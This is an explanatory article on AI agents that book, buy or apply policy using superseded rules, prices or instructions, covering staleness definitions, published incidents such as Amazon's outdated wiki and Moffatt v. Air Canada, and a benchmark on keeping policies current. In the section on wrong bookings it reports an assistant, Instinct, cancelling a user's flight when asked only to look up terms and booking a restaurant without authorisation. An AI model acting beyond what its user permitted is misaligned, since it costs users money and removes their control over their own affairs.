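# AI Agents That Act on Superseded Rules, Prices or Policies

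## What it means for an agent to act on superseded information

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, some of which change records or spend money. Companies use agents to book travel, buy supplies, file forms and apply company policy to customers and staff. An agent acts on superseded information when it does one of these things relying on a rule, price or instruction that a later version has replaced. People make the same mistake when they use last year's rate card or a form that the tax office has withdrawn. Agents differ from people mostly in how they come to use the old version and how far the mistake spreads before anyone notices it.

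Suppose a company lets its staff spend up to $250 a night on hotels. On 1 March it lowers the limit to $200 for all new bookings. On 3 March an employee asks the company's agent for a room in Denver. The agent finds one at $240, checks the price against the old $250 limit, and books it. The hotel is real and the arithmetic is right, but the company pays $40 a night more than its current rule allows.

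### From a rule to a booking

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, decides at least partly for itself what to do about it, and then acts to reach a goal that a user has set. In practice this is a loop. The model reads the text it has been given, known as its context, and writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a request such as "search for hotels in Denver, 10 to 13 March". Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model takes another turn. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that a failed call reaches the model only as text in that context, and the same is true of a successful one. The model therefore never reads the policy page or the hotel's system directly, only text that was accurate when the software fetched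 it.

The source of record is the system or document whose current content settles a question. For the hotel limit, that is the travel policy in the finance department's system. The email that announced the change, the PDF on the intranet and the line somebody pasted into the agent's instructions are all copies. The room's price has a different source of record, the hotel's reservation system, so even this small task depends on two sources that can change independently.

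The commit step is the tool call that books, pays, files or otherwise changes the outside world, unlike a search for hotels, which changes nothing outside the agent. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, observe that the state an agent saw while planning may no longer hold when it commits, because other people and programs keep changing the same records. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, and have mostly worried about attackers exploiting it. *EnvOS* (2026) treats it as an everyday failure, in which a harmless change happens to occur between the agent's reading and its action. The hotel case is this kind of failure, since the finance department had only updated a page.

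### Superseded and stale

A rule is superseded when a later version replaces it as the authority on the same question, while a copy is stale when it no longer matches its source. When the company superseded the $250 limit on 1 March, every copy of the old policy page became stale.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an exact definition of staleness for tool results. Let *o*ᵢ be what the agent received when it read some resource *R* at step *i*, and let read*ⱼ*(*R*) be what a fresh reading would return at a later step *j*. Then *o*ᵢ is stale at step *j* if it is still in the agent's context and *o*ᵢ ≠ read*ⱼ*(*R*). The definition does not depend on age, so a reading can be stale after two seconds or still match a fresh one after a year.

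The definition also applies when the difference doesn't matter. If finance corrects a spelling mistake on the policy page, the agent's copy becomes stale even though no rule has changed. An agent that books a $190 room while holding the old limit has relied on a stale copy but done no damage, since $190 is within both limits. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar pair of cases from computing infrastructure, in which an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation, and then the snapshot's version number goes up. An audit note may have caused the change, leaving the snapshot fit for use, or the snapshot may have failed a new check. The agent can't tell which happened from the version number alone.

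A later date alone does not make one document supersede another. A draft policy from 2 March does not replace the $200 limit, and neither does a limit that another subsidiary sets for its own staff. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives two examples of supersession, a later court overruling a precedent and a recall overtaking a drug approval. The older document still correctly states what applied in the past. An auditor going through February's expense claims needs the $250 figure. Under the grading instructions in *PACMI* (2026), a study of outdated agent memories, using an old fact to answer a question about the past is not an error.

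### Where the $250 can come from

The old limit could have reached the agent in four ways. The card statement for the Denver room would look the same in each case, so only a record of the agent's context can show which one occurred.

A language model learns facts from training data that ends at a cutoff date. The data also spans many years, which matters as much as the cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a test on 18 facts that change on a regular cycle, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics. Base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants, gave the answer that was current at their cutoff to 4% of prompts and a real but older answer to 81%, so they were behind even their own training data. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes cases in which a model gives the older fact by default even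 though the newer one can be recovered from it.

Training data is unlikely to include a private company's hotel limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists missing internal documents as a limitation separate from the training cutoff. A model is more likely to rely on an outdated rule from its training when the rule is public, such as a government's lodging rates, or when a company has trained the model further on its own handbooks.

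**Retrieved documents** can give an agent superseded information. Many agents search a company's files and paste the best-matching passages into the context. The search typically scores passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, and two versions of one policy are nearly identical in meaning. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions score almost the same, and the search cannot distinguish them without some signal about time. In the hotel case, the February and March PDFs would rank next to each other in the results, if the March one had been indexed.

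The problem can be worse when the replacement document uses different words from the original. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* describes a search of 2,300 documents to find out whether a flaw in a software library was still unpatched. The original warning came up readily, but the release note announcing the fix ranked 420th because it was written in terms of releases and version numbers. A search for "hotel limit" could miss a finance memo headed "Q1 cost measures" in the same way.

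Some agents keep notes from earlier work and reread them in later tasks. An agent that booked twenty trips in February may have a note that hotels up to $250 are fine. If the limit is later lowered, correcting the note is not always enough. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with an old memory, found that a model that recognises a memory as outdated does not always act on the updated fact. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) attributes part of the problem to what a response leaves unsaid. An itinerary with a $240 hotel can rely on the old limit without mentioning it, so checking the itinerary's statements would not reveal the error.

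The superseded information can be an earlier tool result. Suppose the employee first asked on 28 February. The agent opened the real policy page, read $250, and then waited three days for the employee to confirm the dates. It had consulted the source of record, and the result was still in its context when it resumed. Liu and colleagues give a similar example with an online shop. The agent reads a configuration file that sets free shipping at $100, somebody lowers the threshold to $50, and the agent reports that a $60 order does not qualify.

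They also measured it on 40 question-answering tasks. Their software altered a fact in a file, let the agent read the altered version, and then restored the original. The agents could have reopened the file at any time. With no help, the three models tested answered 20, 15 and 24 of the 40 questions correctly, whereas all three answered all 40 correctly when nothing was altered. Every alteration targeted a fact the answer depended on, so these scores indicate how agents cope with such a change, not how often one happens in ordinary work. Agents may fail partly because they have little sense of time passing. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, argue that agents assume by default that nothing has changed between messages and so skip checks they need. In their tests, agents also made the opposite mistake of looking up information again when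 it was unlikely to have changed.

### Compared with a wrong chat answer

If the employee had asked a chatbot for the limit and read "$250", the company would not yet have lost anything. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls the chatbot's failure informational and the agent's operational, because a reader can discard a wrong answer, while a wrong action has already changed something. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* gives the example of restaurants, where a chatbot fails by listing the wrong places and dates and an agent fails by booking them.

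How much it matters that an agent acted on superseded information depends largely on how difficult or expensive the action is to undo. A hotel room booked at a flexible rate can be cancelled for free, but cancelling a prepaid room may cost the full price of the stay. Wang and colleagues, who classified 695 publicly reported failures involving AI systems, point out that an action can be undone only if whatever is needed to undo it still exists and is within reach.

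An agent can also repeat the same error many times. If it makes forty three-night bookings, each $40 a night over the limit, the company overspends by $4,800, and no single booking is large enough to attract attention. Forty employees asking a chatbot would get the same wrong number, but any one of them might remember the announcement. Errors spread within a single task too. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent builds a table early on without excluding deleted records, and every later analysis reuses the table. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that the agent usually proceeds without comment. It leaves no record of the assumption it made, and nobody gets a chance to question it.

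Mistakes based on superseded information are especially hard to spot because the same action would once have been correct. The Denver booking would have been correct on 27 February, and the manager who glances at it has approved dozens like it. The policy behind it is genuine, so checks designed to catch forgeries don't flag it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), on agents that consult withdrawn policies in their memory, notes that a company's own revoked policy passes every test of where it came from. The model's tone doesn't reveal the mistake either. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) used existing methods that look for uncertainty or error to try to pick out facts that had changed since a model's cutoff. These methods scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier they trained for this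 purpose on the models' internal states scored 0.80 to 0.93, so those states do contain information about which facts are outdated, but ordinary confidence checks don't detect it.

An employee who reads "$250" in a chat and books the room a minute later runs up the same bill as an agent that books it directly. All twelve types of failure that Wang and colleagues identified occurred at both high autonomy and low autonomy, where a person takes part at each step, and 453 of the 695 cases were low-autonomy. One type was concentrated at high autonomy. Of the 60 cases in which people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, 54 involved agents working largely on their own. These counts cover only cases that reached the press and the incident databases, so they cannot establish how common each type is. They do fit the idea that the person's opportunity to step in is what separates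 the two settings, and that it helps only when the person has better information than the machine. An approval screen that shows "$240, within the $250 limit" gives a manager who missed the announcement no reason to refuse.

### Staleness, invention and misreading

An agent can book the $240 room for reasons unrelated to the 1 March change, and each reason requires a different fix.

The agent may have invented the limit, for example by using $300, a figure the company has never used, when it had no access to the travel policy. Cursor's support agent similarly told customers about a single-device rule that did not exist. The version history of the source of record usually shows whether a limit was superseded or invented, since it includes the old $250 limit, with an end date, but not the $300 one. A safeguard that only checks whether a cited policy exists will therefore catch inventions but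 miss superseded rules.

Elbadry and colleagues make the same distinction for facts in training data. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B until 2023, and C since then. If a model whose training data ends in 2022 names A or B as today's coach, its answer is outdated. If it names D, who never had the job, it has probably invented the answer, though they caution that a gap in the recorded history would look the same. A second classifier on the models' internal states distinguished invented names from the most outdated ones (A, in this example) with an average score of 0.96. In the test on recurring facts, 15% of the base models' answers were invented and 81% were older truths.

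An agent misreads a rule when it has the current version in view but misapplies it, so fresher data would not help. For example, a page lists a $200 limit, and the agent takes that as the limit before some surcharge or copies the number wrongly. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent errors that involve no attacker, includes one where a tool returns a price of $120 and the agent reports $90.

Misreading and staleness can be hard to tell apart because the old and new versions are often in the context together. In one set of runs in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the latest value was among the retrieved notes in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30. The other 25 count as ignoring the value, whether the agent used an older one or went wrong in some other way. If an agent has both the old $250 limit and the new $200 limit in its context and books at $240, the error could be either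 kind. One test is to delete the old figure and run the case again. If the agent now keeps to $200, the old figure caused the error, and removing it fixes the problem. If it still books at $240, the agent is misapplying the rule.

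## What the documented incidents show

Nobody outside a company can delete an old figure from its agent's context and run the case again. To judge a published incident, a reader has to rely on whatever the company, a customer or a court has disclosed. Five questions help to sort it:

1. Which version of the rule, price or instruction did the action rely on?
2. When did a newer version replace it?
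3. Could the agent or person have reached the current version at the time?
4. Who or what carried out the commit step?
5. What changed as a result?

In the Denver hotel example, the agent relied on a $250 limit that was replaced on 1 March, although the current limit was available in the finance department's system. It made a three-night booking that costs the company $120 too much. Published incidents rarely include all these details, and each missing detail limits what a reader can conclude. If nobody knows which version the tool relied on, it may have invented or misread the information. If the replacement date is missing, the information may have been correct when the tool used it and changed afterwards. If the current version was unavailable, checking the source again would not have helped.

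### Amazon's outdated wiki

The clearest mention of an outdated source comes from Amazon. Its retail website had several outages within about a week in March 2026, and some press reports blamed AI-written code. Amazon replied in a public statement that only one incident had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

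The same statement describes the cause as "unrelated to AI". Amazon blames a user error by an engineering team, which its systems allowed to have a broader impact than it should have had. Both descriptions can be true, because an engineer can act on bad advice and safeguards can then fail to contain the mistake. The advice still matters to anyone building an agent, since an agent with the engineer's permissions could have made the same change without a person involved. It is unclear whether the tool repeated an old instruction from the wiki or added a mistake of its own.

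*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) presents Amazon's reply alongside press reports that give AI a larger role. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss it. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. These reports give reason to doubt that AI tools mattered as little as Amazon suggests, but they contain no new information about the wiki.

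The size of the wiki incident is unknown. The headline on Roytburg's article blames advice from an old wiki for the website's crashes. The article describes a six-hour outage on 5 March that locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. Amazon does not connect the wiki advice to that outage, and calls the outages "separate, unrelated operational issues". NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, attributes the 5 March outage to a production change that bypassed the formal documentation and approval process. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* also mentions an erroneous code deployment.

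Another outage, on 2 March, produced wrong delivery times at checkout and about 120,000 lost orders. According to NDTV, Amazon's AI assistant Q helped to trigger it. If that is right, and if Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI tools, the 2 March outage may be the incident involving the wiki, but this is only an inference. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* covers both outages and the wiki statement without linking them.

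Amazon has not identified the wiki page or said when it went out of date. It later updated its "internal guidance", which might mean that correct instructions had been missing, or that Amazon gave engineers new advice about relying on AI tools. The incident shows old information reaching a live system through an AI tool, but a person made the change, so it is not a case of an agent acting on superseded information.

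### Orders for goods no longer on sale

Another Amazon product, "Buy For Me", is a closer example of an agent itself acting. The feature shows other retailers' products in Amazon's search results. Gehan and McLaughlin report that, according to Amazon, an AI agent completes the purchase on the retailer's site when a customer chooses to buy one.

Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reports that Angie Chua, who runs a small stationery brand in California, noticed a run of unusual orders from a "Buy For Me" email address in late December 2025. She had never signed up for the programme. Many of the orders were for products that were out of stock or that she no longer sold. She cancelled several and refunded the buyers. According to BusinessCloud, two sellers made similar complaints to the Financial Times about orders for items that were out of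 stock, wrongly priced or mislabelled.

An old copy of Chua's catalogue would explain the orders for discontinued goods. Amazon says it takes product information from merchants' sites and refreshes it "regularly". If a shop deleted a product on Monday and Amazon next refreshed its copy on Thursday, shoppers could keep ordering the product for three days. The agent still has to place the order with the shop itself, so it probably had a chance to detect that the product was gone.

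It is less clear why Chua's shop accepted the orders. A shop's software would normally reject an order for an item it no longer lists. The items may have been hidden from visitors but still active in the shop's system, in which case her own system also did not match what she meant to sell. Neither Chua nor Amazon has published enough detail to settle this.

Outdated information cannot explain every merchant complaint. One of Chua's listings, for a vinyl sticker, had a photo of pants, which she has never sold. Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, was able to buy a product from the password-protected wholesale section of her own site, which is an access problem. The wrong prices in the Financial Times report might have been old, or the software might have misread the current ones.

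Even so, this is the only case here in which outdated information plausibly explains an agent's orders. It resulted in only a handful of cancelled purchases and refunds for one seller, plus the time she spent sorting them out.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI's attempt to sell goods inside ChatGPT ran into the same difficulty with stock, but a person approved every purchase. OpenAI announced Instant Checkout in *Buy it in ChatGPT* on 29 September 2025, starting with single items from Etsy sellers in the United States. A shopper tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. ChatGPT then passed them to the merchant, whose system accepted or declined the order and took the payment. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* points out that genuinely agentic shopping would require more autonomy than such products had.

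OpenAI scaled the feature back in March 2026 and moved purchases to merchants' own apps and websites. It said it did this because the initial version lacked the flexibility it wanted to offer.

Low use seems to have mattered most. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that Etsy did not get many sales from Instant Checkout. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told Wired that conversion rates were three times lower for products sold inside the chatbot than for those that required clicking through to another site. He said customers were afraid of receiving five separate boxes when they wanted one. In Forrester's March 2026 survey, regular users of AI answer engines said completing a purchase was what they did least there.

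Keeping product data current was also a problem. ChatGPT's product data came from merchants' feeds or from software that read their websites, and Forrester says out-of-stock items appeared as a result. Its analysts call inventory management "disastrously absent from the plan". Forrester's later analysis, *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, makes the same criticism. A retail executive had told Modern Retail in October 2025 that the feature needed real-time stock tracking before it would be ready, and according to the article it never became ready.

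Low use and outdated product data probably reinforced each other. Landymore, drawing on reporting by The Information, argues in *OpenAI’s Pivot Into Shopping Has Been a Disaster* that low use left OpenAI with little incentive to supply live prices for millions of products. Slightly outdated data could cause a transaction to fail. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* lists accurate product data as a difficulty alongside signing up merchants, handling baskets of more than one item and connecting loyalty schemes. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difficulty mattered.

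More frequent updates would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. According to Forrester's *A Holiday Season Gift-Wrapped In Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI accepted new product data from merchants every 15 minutes. If a shop sends an update at noon, sells its last lamp at 12:01 and sends the next update at 12:15, ChatGPT can offer the lamp for 14 minutes after it sells out. If the shop updates only once a day, ChatGPT can offer it for almost 24 hours.

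However, the merchant could still decline the order, so a stale listing was more likely to end in a failed purchase than in a wrong one. None of these accounts describes a customer who paid an old price or bought something that was unavailable. Instant Checkout is evidence that keeping many merchants' data current is difficult and that this difficulty can make a shopping service worse, but not that an agent took a wrong action. The arrangement that replaced it moves the final purchase step closer to the source of record. Instacart, for instance, sends ChatGPT users to its own website to check out, where it can show current stock and prices.

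### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A chatbot's wrong answer can cost money even when the software takes no action, as a dispute with Air Canada shows. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But under the policy on Air Canada's bereavement travel page, customers could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November, which Air Canada refused.

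Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and rejected its argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

The decision doesn't establish that the wrong answer came from an old policy. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. That is as consistent with an answer that had never been correct as with a script left over from an earlier policy. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the decision contains no history of the bereavement rules. The chatbot may not even have run on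 a language model, since the exchange took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A link to the current rule does little good if the reader has no reason to doubt the answer that contains it. The chatbot's answer linked to the bereavement page, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information there. Rivers replied that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

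### Wrong prices and unwanted bookings

Reports of AI systems getting prices and bookings wrong became more common in 2026, but few of them verifiably involve outdated information.

The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) describes two studies of chatbot answers. In one, Product.ai checked 913 answers that gave a price and found that 85% matched the current listed price. The other 137 or so were off by a median of $300. There is no breakdown of these errors by cause, so some may have been outdated prices and others made up.

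The second study looked more closely at what had gone wrong. BeSeenByAI, a company that sells services to make websites more visible to AI systems, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity for the prices of 136 businesses whose websites showed none. About 78.5% of the responses stated a price anyway. The researchers then checked 38 cases in which the assistants appeared to disagree:

- In 17 cases the assistants had compared different plans or billing periods.
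- Ten were wrong numbers for the right company.
- Six concerned a different business with the same name.
- Four were effectively the same figure, and one was the researchers' own data error.

Old prices could account for some of the ten wrong numbers, but the researchers did not count them separately. Ben Pines, a co-founder of BeSeenByAI, names outdated pages on a company's own website as one of four sources of wrong prices, along with third-party sites, competitors' prices and prices the AI made up. All ten wrong numbers appeared in chat answers, and no purchase was involved.

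In the incidents involving personal assistants, the software certainly acted, but nothing suggests that it relied on old information. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects complaints about Instinct, an assistant that users connect to their credit cards and calendars. One user reportedly asked it to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and it cancelled the flight. A man in Los Angeles had to pay a $200 fee after it booked a restaurant table without his authorisation. These errors concern what the user asked for or permitted, so they don't count as actions on superseded information. The article's only example of such an action is a hypothetical bot that books a non-refundable flight for a meeting the chief executive has just rescheduled.

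### Why so few cases come to light

Only the "Buy For Me" orders appear to involve an agent acting independently on an outdated source, and that explanation rests on sellers' accounts and a guess about Amazon's copy of the catalogue. In the Amazon wiki incident, the best-documented example of an outdated source, a person took the action. The incidents involving Instinct are the best-documented examples of independent action, but there is no sign that an outdated source played a part. There is too little evidence to estimate how often agents act on superseded information, or even to say whether such errors are rare.

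Part of the reason is that outsiders can see what an agent did but not the information it used. Chua could see that somebody had ordered a product she had withdrawn, but she could not inspect the listing data that Amazon's agent had used. Amazon could inspect it, but companies in its position have little reason to publish what they find. Amazon's one sentence about the wiki appeared in a statement that disputed press coverage. Air Canada did not explain its chatbot even when it had a legal claim to defend.

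Many errors also leave no clear record once someone has corrected them. A seller can refund a buyer without noting why the order was wrong. If a merchant's system declines an order for a sold-out lamp, the shopper sees a failed purchase and probably picks another lamp.

People may not know that an agent was involved. Amanda Stewart, who owns a children's clothing brand in Utah, received around 16 "Buy For Me" orders and fulfilled some of them before she realised they came through Amazon. She found out about the programme from a video Chua had posted. An agent's booking at last month's hotel limit could similarly be mistaken for an employee's. A wrong rate in a tax or customs filing may go unnoticed until an audit, when it can be hard to establish what the agent had read.

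The table below applies the five questions to each case. "Unknown" means that the published accounts leave the point open.

| Case | Version used | When replaced | Current version within reach? | Who or what acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon wiki, 2026 | Outdated internal wiki | Unknown | Unknown | An engineer | An incident of unknown size |
| "Buy For Me", 2025 | Probably an old product listing | Unknown | Probably, at the shop | An agent, after a customer chose to buy | Cancelled orders and refunds |
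| Instant Checkout, 2025–26 | Product data that could lag behind stock | Varied by product | Yes, at the merchant | The shopper, with the merchant's acceptance | No specific wrong purchase reported |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2022 | Unknown; no finding of an old policy | Unknown | Yes, through a link | The customer | Two tickets bought at full fare |
| Chatbot price answers, 2026 | Old pages in an unknown share of errors | Unknown | Sometimes | Nobody | Nothing |
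| Instinct bookings, 2026 | No sign of an old version | Not applicable | Not applicable | An agent | A cancelled flight and a $200 fee |

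## Keeping company policies current inside the agent

In an incident at Amazon, an AI tool based its advice on an outdated internal wiki. A company that gives an agent its policies runs the same risk with every page. To keep the agent current, somebody has to collect the documents, decide which have authority, put the rules where the agent will read them, update those rules when policy changes, and remove the old versions.

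*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in simulated customer support. A language model, called the builder, reads a company's records and writes the software for a support agent. The builder then updates the same agent five times as the company changes its policies.

### Collecting the documents and deciding which have authority

Current rules often appear outside the official policy pages. In Context2Agent Bench they are in playbooks, quick-reference sheets, change logs and team chats, alongside outdated drafts. The builder that ran on a DeepSeek model dismissed everything outside the playbooks, including the chats, as "distractors". Devanathan and colleagues say this is one reason it trailed the leading builder, Claude Opus 5.5. In the hotel example, finance might announce the $200 limit in a chat and update the PDF a week later. If the builder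 ignored chats, the agent would apply the old limit for that week. But someone in the same chats may misremember the old limit, so collecting them makes it harder to decide what has authority.

Software can do much of the sorting. Sediqin, Thoppanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *GVD*, describe a system that groups documents into families of versions and then compares their rules. When a new document arrives, the system calculates two shares:

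- *S*f is the share of the new document's rules that have a close match in an older document.
- *S*r is the share of the older document's rules that have a close match in the new one.

It treats the two as versions of one document only if both shares are at least 0.75. Within a family, another model then checks whether each new rule repeats, contradicts or refines an existing one.

On 120 guideline documents from real companies, the system made 4,396 decisions about individual rules. It discarded 2,719 rules as duplicates and added 1,173 as new. It sent 381, about 9% of the decisions, to human reviewers. Of these, 187 contradicted an existing rule and 194 refined one, for example by adding a condition. Reviewers also checked a sample of the decisions the system had handled alone and found no missed contradictions.

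The two-way test can separate a short amendment from the policy it amends. Suppose a three-rule finance memo lowers the hotel limit in a 40-rule travel policy from $250 to $200. All three memo rules may match the policy, so *S*f is 1, but they match only about three of the policy's 40 rules, so *S*r is about 0.075. The system then puts the memo in its own family, and because it compares rules within a family, it could miss the conflict between the two limits.

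Finding a contradiction doesn't show which rule is in force, since the newer document may be a draft. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, propose recording which rule is in force. Each document has a status, and in the strict mode someone other than the author must approve a version before agents can normally read it. Sulpovar's company, PromptOwl, maintains the software. Approval helps only if the process also covers withdrawing old documents. If finance publishes a memo that changes a limit but leaves the old policy page as it is, the agent has two approved limits.

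### Six ways to store the rules

Context2Agent Bench compares six designs at a fictional airline, Skyway Air. The airline starts with 10,398 documents and chats, only a small fraction of which contain customer-support rules, and ends with 10,684. The test consists of an initial build and five updates. At each update, new documents arrive, existing pages change and retired pages go into an archive, but the builder gets no list of changes. Each call to the model can contain at most 12,000 tokens (pieces of words), so the agent cannot read everything at once.

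The designs differ in what the builder stores and how the agent reads it:

- Raw documents with a search index: the builder splits the documents into passages, and the agent retrieves those closest to its query in wording or meaning.
- Raw documents with a terminal: the agent uses read-only commands to list, search and open the original files.
- Compiled notes with a search index: the builder rewrites the documents as linked notes, one topic per note, and the agent searches the notes.
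- Compiled notes with a terminal: the agent explores the notes with the same read-only commands.
- Prompts and workflows: the builder turns the policies into instructions and step-by-step procedures, which the software loads in parts, without any search tool.
- Knowledge graph: the builder extracts facts and the links between them, and the agent looks up a fact and follows its links.

Compiled notes are also called an LLM wiki, after a proposal that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in early 2026. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) explains that a model processes the sources once, and all later queries go to the resulting pages. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) found that such pages gave better answers to knowledge-heavy questions than ordinary passage search, but took more resources to build. The paper left large-scale maintenance to future work.

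Six builder models each produced all six designs for Skyway Air, and every finished agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. For grading, Devanathan and colleagues removed the source documents, so the agent had only what its builder had stored. Simulated customers brought it tickets. Some withheld details until the agent asked, and others gave a wrong detail and corrected it in the next message. A ticket passed only if the airline's records ended up exactly as its policy required, for instance with the right credit paid and no other changes. A scripted agent that followed the correct rules had already solved every ticket.

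The benchmark also includes Redwood Inference, a fictional seller of AI computing services whose document collection grows from 26 to 79. In this part, builders choose their own design. Another 67 tickets test what happens when the documents are incomplete, contradictory or badly organised. The benchmark has 668 tickets and 15,571 graded conversations in total.

### What happens when a rule changes

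Devanathan and colleagues sorted the tickets at each update by whether the rule behind them was new, unchanged or changed. The table gives the percentage of tickets that each Skyway Air design passed.

| Design | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 59 | 53 | 55 |
| Compiled notes, terminal | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| Prompts and workflows | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Raw documents, terminal | 56 | 52 | 45 |
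| Compiled notes, search index | 49 | 45 | 46 |
| Raw documents, search index | 47 | 41 | 34 |

Agents with raw documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones. The drop was 3 to 7 points for designs in which the builder had compiled the rules into notes, prompts or a graph. According to Devanathan and colleagues, this is because a raw collection keeps the superseded playbook alongside its replacement, whereas a builder that rewrites a note overwrites the old value.

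Tickets about changed rules may be harder, which could explain part of each drop. Comparing designs on the same tickets avoids this problem. Among agents with a terminal, compiled notes beat raw documents by 1 point on new rules, 4 on unchanged rules and 6 on changed ones. Among agents with a search index, compiled notes led by 2, 4 and 12 points. Compiling the rules therefore helped considerably more with changed rules than with new ones.

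Replacing the agent's search index with a terminal raised overall pass rates by roughly 9 to 10 points, whether the agent read compiled notes or raw documents. A terminal lets the agent see a page's headings and look for words such as "draft" or "archived", which a retrieved passage may lack. Agents that read compiled notes cost less than half as much per ticket as agents that read raw documents. With a terminal, this saving covered the extra cost of building and updating the notes after about 80 tickets.

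An agent working from raw documents can pay the wrong amount even when it avoids the superseded one. On one ticket, a passenger's flight lands over four hours late. During the benchmark, the airline raises its compensation for such delays from $150 to $175 for requests handled from 15 August. No agent paid the old $150 after the change, in 288 attempts at this ticket and one other. But an agent with raw documents and a search index looked up the August update and then paid $200, a figure from a misleading page about a "Phase 2" rate. The same builder's agent with compiled notes and a search index passed the ticket at all six stages.

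However, compiled notes are copies, and the model that writes them can make mistakes. Airbnb limits the damage by using notes only to find source material. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Airbnb's support staff with about 2,700 pages of notes that point to 2,881 articles. The agent must quote its evidence from the articles, and software rejects any quotation that does not match its article word for word. A stronger model checked all 3,168 links from notes to articles and found about 4% faulty. A faulty link can make the agent miss an article, but the software still rejects misquotations.

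Airbnb's system supplied sufficient evidence in 83.3% of 132 cases, compared with 59.8% with the company's existing search service. The notes may not explain the whole difference, because the search service ran inside a simpler procedure that could not go back for missing evidence. Like other checks on where a rule came from, the word-for-word match does not detect whether an article has been superseded.

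An update can fail because the builder doesn't find the new documents. Redwood Inference's first update included dozens of new pages as well as edits to existing ones. The builder running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected documents by modification date, missed the newly added files, and produced an agent whose pass rate fell sharply. Modification dates are a poor guide because a copied file can keep its old date. For Skyway Air, Devanathan and colleagues evened out the dates and told builders not to compare the documents with earlier copies. A real company can make that comparison, so finding changes should be easier in practice.

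Each combination of builder and design ran only once, so small differences in these results could be due to chance, although the figures for each design pool 1,866 tickets across six builders. Every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results may not carry over to other models. A stronger model might handle raw documents better.

### Old versions, missing rules and silence

Missing a rule generally did more harm than keeping an occasional old one. On a Skyway Air ticket about a hotel refund, agents that held three or four old versions still passed all 14 attempts. The agents with raw documents and a terminal had superseded copies of nearly a third of their active rules, but on new and unchanged rules they scored only 1 or 2 points lower than the prompts-and-workflows agents.

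When agents held every rule a ticket needed, they passed about seven in ten tickets, but only about one in three when the store also held six or more old versions. This is a correlation, and rules with many old versions may also be harder to apply. Devanathan and colleagues recorded which versions an agent held, but not whether a particular old version caused a particular mistake. Still, such a large drop is a good reason to clear out old versions regularly.

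Outdated documents seem to do less harm in small collections. When Devanathan and colleagues added clearly dated drafts and archived pages to a few dozen Redwood documents, accuracy held up, mostly because the builders read every file and discarded the outdated ones. Sulpovar and colleagues found something similar with 30 questions about a small collection in which archived versions of six documents contradicted the current ones. An agent using keyword search answered 93% correctly with the archived versions in the index and 90% without them, a difference of one question, though at least one wrong answer came from an archived document. The Redwood test did not include contradictions without a date or "draft" label, which real collections can contain.

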